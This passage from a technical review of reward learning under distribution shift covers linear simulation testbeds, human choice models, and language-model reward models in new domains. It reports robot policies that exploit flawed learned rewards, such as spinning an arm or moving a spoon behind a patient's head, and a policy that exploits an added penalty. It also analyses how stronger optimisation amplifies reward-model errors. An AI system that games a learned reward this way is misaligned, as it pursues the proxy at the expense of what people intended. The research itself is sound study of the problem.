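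Villin and colleagues tested the rule on small random environments with 20 states and five actions. They built sets of ten environments and controlled how similar the environments in each set were. When all ten gave the same information about the reward, every method performed about equally well, as expected from a no-shift control. The next table shows the worst regret, multiplied by 100, in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. In the "evenly different" sets, all pairs of environments differed to a similar degree, while the "unevenly different" sets mixed similar environments with unusual ones.

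| How the learner picks environments | Evenly different set | Unevenly different set |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Expected regret, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Two phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

In the sets of evenly different environments, almost all the improvement came from using more than one environment, and cycling through them was nearly as good as choosing among them. Choosing mattered in the uneven sets, where the learner concentrated on a few environments that represented the rest and on the most unusual one.

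The largest saving came in a second experiment, with 100 mazes of 49 squares each and three goals of unknown value. Choosing by information gain from the start took 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that cycling reached with 100, which is the basis for the paper's figure of "up to five times fewer demonstrations". Regret was measured in the same 100 mazes the learner could choose from, not in new ones. The proof does not cover this version, which has no first phase. The two-phase version, which used cycling for a third of its demonstrations, caught up after about 60.

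The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. If such a maze is open, the expert wanders evenly over the squares it can reach, which shows that they are all worth the same.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

The mathematics also applies to comparisons. Picture an environment with a single decision, where one action produces trajectory A and the other produces trajectory B. A demonstration there is simply an answer to a comparison. Its information matrix is

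β p(1 − p) δδᵀ,

where p is the probability of picking A and δ is the difference in features. This is the Fisher information of the answer divided by β. The information gain becomes β p(1 − p) δᵀI_n⁻¹δ, which is high when the answer is uncertain and the trajectories differ in ways the learner knows little about. The 1/n rate then holds for comparisons too, and so does the permanent error for features that are constant in every available source.

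However, with 15 features, the constants in the proof require at least 1.5 million comparisons before the second phase can begin, whatever the value of β, so the guarantee does not apply to a learner that stops after a few dozen answers. Villin and colleagues call their first phase conservative, and in their experiments the learner did best without it. The proof also assumes that the final policy is somewhat random, like the expert's, so it does not cover a planner that always takes the trajectory with the highest learned reward.

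A wrong value of β does less harm when the planner takes the best trajectory under the learned weights. It only changes the length of the weight vector, so the planner still makes the same choice. In the setting of Villin and colleagues, a wrong β makes the learned policy too random or not random enough, which adds an error that more demonstrations cannot remove.

There is no reason to expect the fivefold saving to carry over to comparisons. A demonstration in the maze experiment contains 100 actions, whereas a comparison provides at most one bit. Fixed environments also restrict demonstrations more than comparisons. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' mazes, the expert always walks to the nearest of three goals, so even unlimited demonstrations reveal nothing about the other two. A learner that uses comparisons could ask the expert to compare a path to a distant goal with a path to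 the nearest one in the same maze. It needs a new environment only to learn about features that barely vary across the possible trajectories in the old one.

CRED and the rule of Villin and colleagues also don't account for a target outside the environments where the learner can ask, which limits both under feature shift. Suppose a version of the 15-feature testbed has three sources. In each, a different group of five features has variance 1 and the other ten have variance 0.04. In the target, only the first group varies. If the learner divides its questions equally among the sources, the average variance of that group is 0.36. If it knows the target, it can ask every question in the first source, where the group's variance is 1, and it needs about a third as many answers.

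## What a linear simulation leaves out

A linear benchmark gives the learner exactly the features the person cares about and the formula used to generate the answers, and the experimenter fixes the target in advance. None of this is guaranteed when a system learns from real people. Researchers have run experiments without these assumptions, and a slightly modified linear testbed could reproduce some of the failures they found.

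### Irrelevant and missing features

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural-network reward models on three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards. In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its fingertip to a target. The other two tasks come from Assistive Gym, the simulator that Ellis and colleagues used for their robot-arm transfer. In one, the robot feeds a patient, and in the other, it scratches an itch on the patient's arm.

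For each task, the researchers generated 324 trajectories by mixing an expert's actions with random ones, and labelled all 52,326 pairs without errors. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
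| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training can't explain these failures, because in each task the failing policy scored higher under the learned reward than the successful one did. In Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. More comparisons helped mainly in the feeding task, where the success rate rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with the full set.

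Eight of the 13 inputs in Reacher, including joint speeds, have no effect on the true reward. Fast-moving states happened to have slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the network learned a small positive value for speed. The policy then folded the arm and spun it at speeds that were rare in training. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, performance improved drastically.

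A linear reward can fail in the same way. Suppose the learned weight on joint speed is 0.02 when the true weight is zero. If speed has a standard deviation of 1 in the source, the error typically changes a trajectory's reward by 0.02, which hardly affects the ranking. A planner that can spin the arm at a speed of 100 gains 2 in learned reward, so it will do this even if the true reward falls by almost 2. To include this failure in a benchmark, an experimenter can add features with a true weight of zero and let the planner push them far beyond their source range.

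The feeding task failed for a different reason. The robot should minimise the distance between spoon and mouth, but nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front. The network learned to reduce the *signed* distance, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the patient's head. For a linear learner with both signed and absolute distance as features, this would be the earlier problem of features that are almost perfectly correlated in the source.

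A linear benchmark that provides the features doesn't test whether a network can learn them, and the itch-scratching task shows that this can be difficult. In that task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network had all the measurements needed to determine this, yet it failed even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. By contrast, in HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed and speed is one of the inputs, the network learned a roughly correct reward from the larger data sets.

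Hiding a relevant feature can be just as harmful. In another run of the feeding task, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe the food, and 4.0% when it couldn't. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, also without observing the food. The learner therefore needed this information to find out what the person wanted, even though the robot could feed the patient without it.

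To test the effect of a missing feature in a linear benchmark, an experimenter can compute the answers from all the features and hide one from the learner. In the 15-feature testbed, with equal weights and independent features, hiding one feature limits the share of correctly ranked pairs to about 92%. The limit is almost the same in source and target, so the hidden feature makes learning harder without making transfer worse.

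Transfer suffers if a hidden feature's correlation with the observed features changes. Suppose a patient values a close spoon and a full spoon equally, but the learner can observe only closeness. If the two features have a correlation of 0.8 in the source, ranking by closeness alone is right for 90% of pairs. If faster robots in the target get closer but spill more, so that the correlation is −0.8, the same ranking is right for only 60%. Neither more answers nor a better query rule can help, because the learner cannot represent the missing feature.

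### People who judge decisions instead of rewards

Even with the right features, a learner can misread the answers. Most methods assume that a person who compares two short segments of behaviour adds up the rewards in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how far each segment departs from the best possible decisions. For a segment without randomness, they measure this as

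V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V(s) is the most reward anyone could still collect from state s. They call it the segment's regret, but *shortfall* avoids confusion with the regret that scores a learned reward.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step and starts five steps west of its goal. In one segment it takes two steps east, and in the other it takes two steps west. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so a respondent who adds up rewards picks at random. The eastward segment ends three steps from the goal and has a shortfall of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The westward one ends seven steps away and has a shortfall of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, a respondent who judges by shortfall picks the eastward segment 98% of the time.

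A learner that assumes summed rewards has to attribute this answer to some feature of the segments. If that feature is steps east minus steps west, the segments differ by 4, and a weight of 1 fits the answer even though the true weight is zero. In a target where the goal lies to the west, the learner would send the robot the wrong way.

Knox and colleagues compared the two models on 100 small grid worlds with randomly generated layouts and rewards. They counted the grids in which each learner reached near-optimal behaviour, meaning more than 90% of the way from random behaviour to the best possible. With 30 comparisons, the shortfall learner did so in 83 grids and the summed-reward learner in 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91.

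Each learner received answers from a respondent who followed the choice model that learner assumed, so both models were correct. The experiment shows that people who judged by shortfall would give more informative answers. It doesn't measure how much worse a learner does when its choice model is wrong.

Evidence about mismatch comes from fifty people who learned the rewards of a delivery game as amounts of money, then made 1,812 comparisons. The shortfall model predicted their answers better than summed reward or guessing, with an average log-loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 and 0.69. A more flexible model reached 0.55 by giving the value of the starting state about half the weight it has in the shortfall formula, so neither simple model was exactly right.

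On the first batch of answers, the summed-reward learner always produced behaviour worse than random, while the shortfall learner was always near-optimal. But this batch exaggerates the harm from the mismatch because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. The batch also provided no information about whether an extra step was good or bad, since both segments in each pair had the same number of steps before any ending. Under the summed-reward model, adding a constant to the reward for every step therefore leaves the predicted answers unchanged, even though that constant can determine whether a robot finishes its delivery or wanders forever. In simulations where the summed-reward model was correct, the summed-reward learner also did worse when its data included no segments that ended early.

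The researchers therefore collected a second batch designed to help the summed-reward learner. Both learners were near-optimal with large samples from the combined data, but the shortfall learner reached that level more often with smaller samples.

The two models agree if both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end, and nothing in the environment is random. The 15-feature testbed of Ellis and colleagues compares feature vectors for whole trajectories, so it avoids the problem. A benchmark that uses segments could measure the effect of a mismatch directly by pairing each kind of respondent with each kind of learner on the same segments and true weights. Simulating the shortfall respondent would require a planner to compute V.

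### When optimisation moves the target

The spinning arm in Reacher also shows that when a system optimises a learned reward, the reward determines which trajectories occur. Linear benchmarks usually leave this out because they fix the set of target trajectories before learning begins.

Tien and colleagues measured the consequences in the feeding task by the EPIC distance between each learned reward and the true reward. They trained one reward model on error-free answers and another on answers from a respondent with β = 1, who erred on about 3% of pairs in the data they checked.

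| States used for the comparison | Error-free answers | Noisy answers |
|---|---|---|
| From reward learning | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| From policy training | 0.130 | 0.164 |

The model trained on noisy answers seemed better on the states from reward learning, but it was worse on the states that arose during policy training. The researchers also added a penalty to keep the policy near the training data, but performance got worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well.

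For language models, developers often balance the learned reward against staying close to the original model. The ideal result has a simple form:

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × exp(learned reward / T).

The temperature T sets how hard the system optimises, and a lower T concentrates more probability on outputs with a high learned reward.

If the features are independent and standard normal and the learned reward is linear, this formula moves the mean of the features from 0 to ŵ/T and changes nothing else. This shift cancels when two trajectories are compared, so the learner ranks the optimised trajectories exactly as well as the original ones. If both weight vectors have length one, the average true reward rises by the cosine of the angle between them divided by T. With a cosine of 0.95 and T = 0.5, the gain is 1.9 instead of the 2 that the true weights would achieve, so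 optimisation does only mild harm here.

A linear simulation leaves out the effect of slight curvature in the true reward. Suppose a person's reward for speed is φ − 0.1φ², which peaks at a speed of 5, and the learner fits a straight line with weight 1. The learner misranks two trajectories only if their speeds add up to more than 10. In a source where speed has mean 0 and variance 1, that happens in fewer than one pair in a trillion. Optimising the learned reward at T = 0.2 raises the mean speed to 5 and the average true reward from −0.1 to 2.4. At T = 0.1, the mean speed is 10, the average true reward is back at −0.1, and the learner misranks almost every pair of the resulting trajectories.

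No test on source comparisons would have revealed the problem. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that average error on the original outputs is the wrong measure. They weight each squared error by exp(true reward / T), which gives the most weight to the outputs that optimisation makes common. Suppose 1% of outputs have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. Errors on the rare outputs then receive 2.7% of the total weight at T = 1 and 60% at T = 0.2.

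Their analysis also covers *feature learning*, which linear benchmarks leave out. The true reward is a curve applied to a single weighted sum of the inputs, and a two-layer network has to learn both the weights and the curve from noisy reward values instead of comparisons. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the learner already had the right features and only needed to weight them.

How hard it is to find the weighted sum u depends on the curve. If the reward rises steadily with u, the two are correlated and the network can find the sum easily. A person with two favourite levels of u might instead have the reward curve −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3). With normally distributed inputs, this reward is uncorrelated with both u and u², and standard training needs on the order of d³ samples for d inputs. Weighting the samples by exp(reward / T) makes the reward correlate with u², which reduces the number of samples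 needed to the order of d. For 15 inputs, that is 15 samples instead of 3,375, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The weighting can also be too strong. If T is very low before the network has found the direction, a few misleading samples with high rewards dominate. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a moderate temperature is enough and needn't rise with the number of inputs. Once the network has found the direction, the developer can lower T to pursue higher rewards.

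However, lowering T makes the remaining errors more harmful. For a curve with an ordinary rounded peak, halving T multiplies the sampling error in the bound by about 2.6. This error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so compensating would take about 45 times as many. Another factor, for how well the training data cover the optimised outputs, can make the increase larger. The bound also grows when the weights come from an earlier, imperfect reward model, as they do in practice. These are upper limits, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

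A benchmark can include this kind of shift by generating the target distribution after learning. With a linear learned reward and normal features, the experimenter only has to draw new trajectories around the mean ŵ/T. The true reward needs curvature that the learner can't represent, or the test will show only the mild harm of the linear case.

### Language models in new domains

Tests on real text combine several of these difficulties, because a language model must learn its own features and the true reward of the people who produced the data is unknown. These tests differ in how much they hold fixed.

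In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained reward models on labelled source text and unlabelled target text. Their method, DIAL, learns preferences from the source text while adjusting the model's internal representation so that a second network can't distinguish source from target. They compared DIAL with training on the source alone and with training on labelled target data.

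| Transfer | Source only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, accuracy | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Tidy to informal writing, accuracy | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled examples to the full data, accuracy | 84.5% | 92% | 100% |
| Argument fragments to whole essays, rank correlation | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The first transfer comes close to a pure feature shift. Wu and Choudhury machine-translated Reddit questions and answers and kept the original votes, so the people and their preferences stayed the same. Training on English alone scored about four percentage points lower than training on the target language, and DIAL closed that gap. The ten examples in the third transfer come from the same distribution as the test data, so the errors there come from too few answers, not a shift. A linear testbed produces the same failure in a control with no shift.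 The essay transfer has the largest gap, but graders may want different things from an essay than from a fragment of one, so the preferences could have changed along with the text.

DIAL rests on a theorem that bounds the target error by the source error plus K/2 times the distance between the source and target feature distributions, where K measures how steeply the learned reward can change. In the 15-feature testbed, that distance is at least 1.7. With learned weights of length one, the bound is therefore at least 0.85 above the source error, which is too loose to be useful because random guessing is wrong only half the time. Yet the shift does almost no harm to a linear learner. Distance between distributions is a poor guide to harm if it includes changes that don't affect the ranking.

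In a synthetic test for misleading shortcuts, a model picks the odd one out of five foods. In the source data, the other four foods always belonged to the same category, such as fruit, so picking the food that was not a fruit always gave the right answer. On other categories, a model trained only on the source data often did no better than chance, while DIAL learned the intended rule. The equivalent in a linear testbed is a shortcut feature that correlates perfectly with the relevant one in the source. DIAL may still keep the wrong rule if the source has one vegetable among fruits and the target has one fruit among vegetables, because it may match fruits with vegetables.

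DIAL can also respond to shifts caused by optimisation. In one experiment, the researchers readapted the reward model to the language model's latest responses after each round of training. The language model had to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous and refuse harmful ones. It improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions.

Le and colleagues used six existing preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They studied *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model learns from the original labels and then labels data for a larger one. They also trained the larger model on the original labels to separate the effect of weak labels from that of the new domain.

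One of these larger models, trained on HelpSteer3, was right on 79.3% of that collection's test pairs and 61.0% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. The same kind of model scored 72.6% on Anthropic's pairs after training on Anthropic's own data. So nearly seven points of the 18-point drop reflect a harder test, and the remaining nearly 12 come from training in a different domain.

That loss averaged 5.2 points across all the transfers with the original labels. Weak labels added only 1.2 points under ordinary training. The researchers suspected that training was pulling the larger model's internal features towards the source, so they added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This reduced the extra loss to 0.2 points. A linear testbed with fixed features can't reproduce this kind of failure, because training changes only the weights.

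The remaining loss could come from any of the differences between collections described earlier, some of which are large. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens (word fragments) and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic's collection. Several annotators gave graded judgements for HelpSteer3, while Anthropic's annotators chose between two responses.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested language models after preference training. In one test, models learned from preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. GPT-5-nano, a small language model, judged whether each summary was better than a human-written one.

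| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Reddit | Wins on Reddit | Wins on news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) fits a reward model first, then has the language model generate several answers and reinforces the better ones. Both methods did about equally well on news, the target, and GRPO's gap between source and target is smaller almost entirely because it did worse on Reddit, the source. Karouzos and colleagues instead interpret the small gap as evidence that GRPO avoids specialising in the source. The model also had a gap of 29 points before any preference training. Measuring a method's loss in the target requires comparing it with training on the target, as in the other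 two studies, rather than with its own score in the source.

The best results on news came from training with a stronger model's summaries of news articles as the preferred answers, which raised DPO's win rate to 78.5%. The same model's summaries of Reddit posts raised it to only 62.9%, so most of the benefit came from training in the right domain. The news summaries also became monotonous. About 10% of them contained a stock sequence of phrases beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human summaries, and the judge's scores didn't reflect this. Linear benchmarks would miss it too, because they score trajectories one at a time and don't measure variety.

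The judge affected the conclusions in another test, where models learned from answers to engineering questions and then answered cooking questions. With the standard judge, the DPO model trained on engineering won 61.5% of the time. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers whose style didn't suit a cooking forum, its win rate fell to 57.6%. The same instruction raised the score of a model trained on synthetic cooking answers from 75.5% to 79.0%.

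### The case for a simple simulation

In a linear simulation, the true reward determines which trajectory is better, so the experimenter knows what perfect weights would score. In the translation experiment, by contrast, models trained on target labels reached only 62% to 69% accuracy. The remaining errors could come from the models' mistakes, disagreement among Reddit users or damage from the translation, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

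A simulation also gives much more precise measurements. Anthropic's helpfulness test has 2,332 pairs, so an accuracy near 61% has a standard error of about one percentage point. A simulation can score the same learned weights on a million pairs, with a standard error of 0.05 points, or compute the mean squared error exactly from ŵ − w\* and the target's covariance matrix.

The stronger argument for simulation is that it can isolate causes. Two text collections can differ in their texts, in what their annotators want and in how reliable those annotators are, all at the same time. A linear testbed represents these as the feature distribution, the true weights and β. An experimenter can change or hold fixed each one and run all eight combinations with the same learners. The results would show which changes lower accuracy and how they interact. For example, noisy answers might do little harm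 until the features shift.
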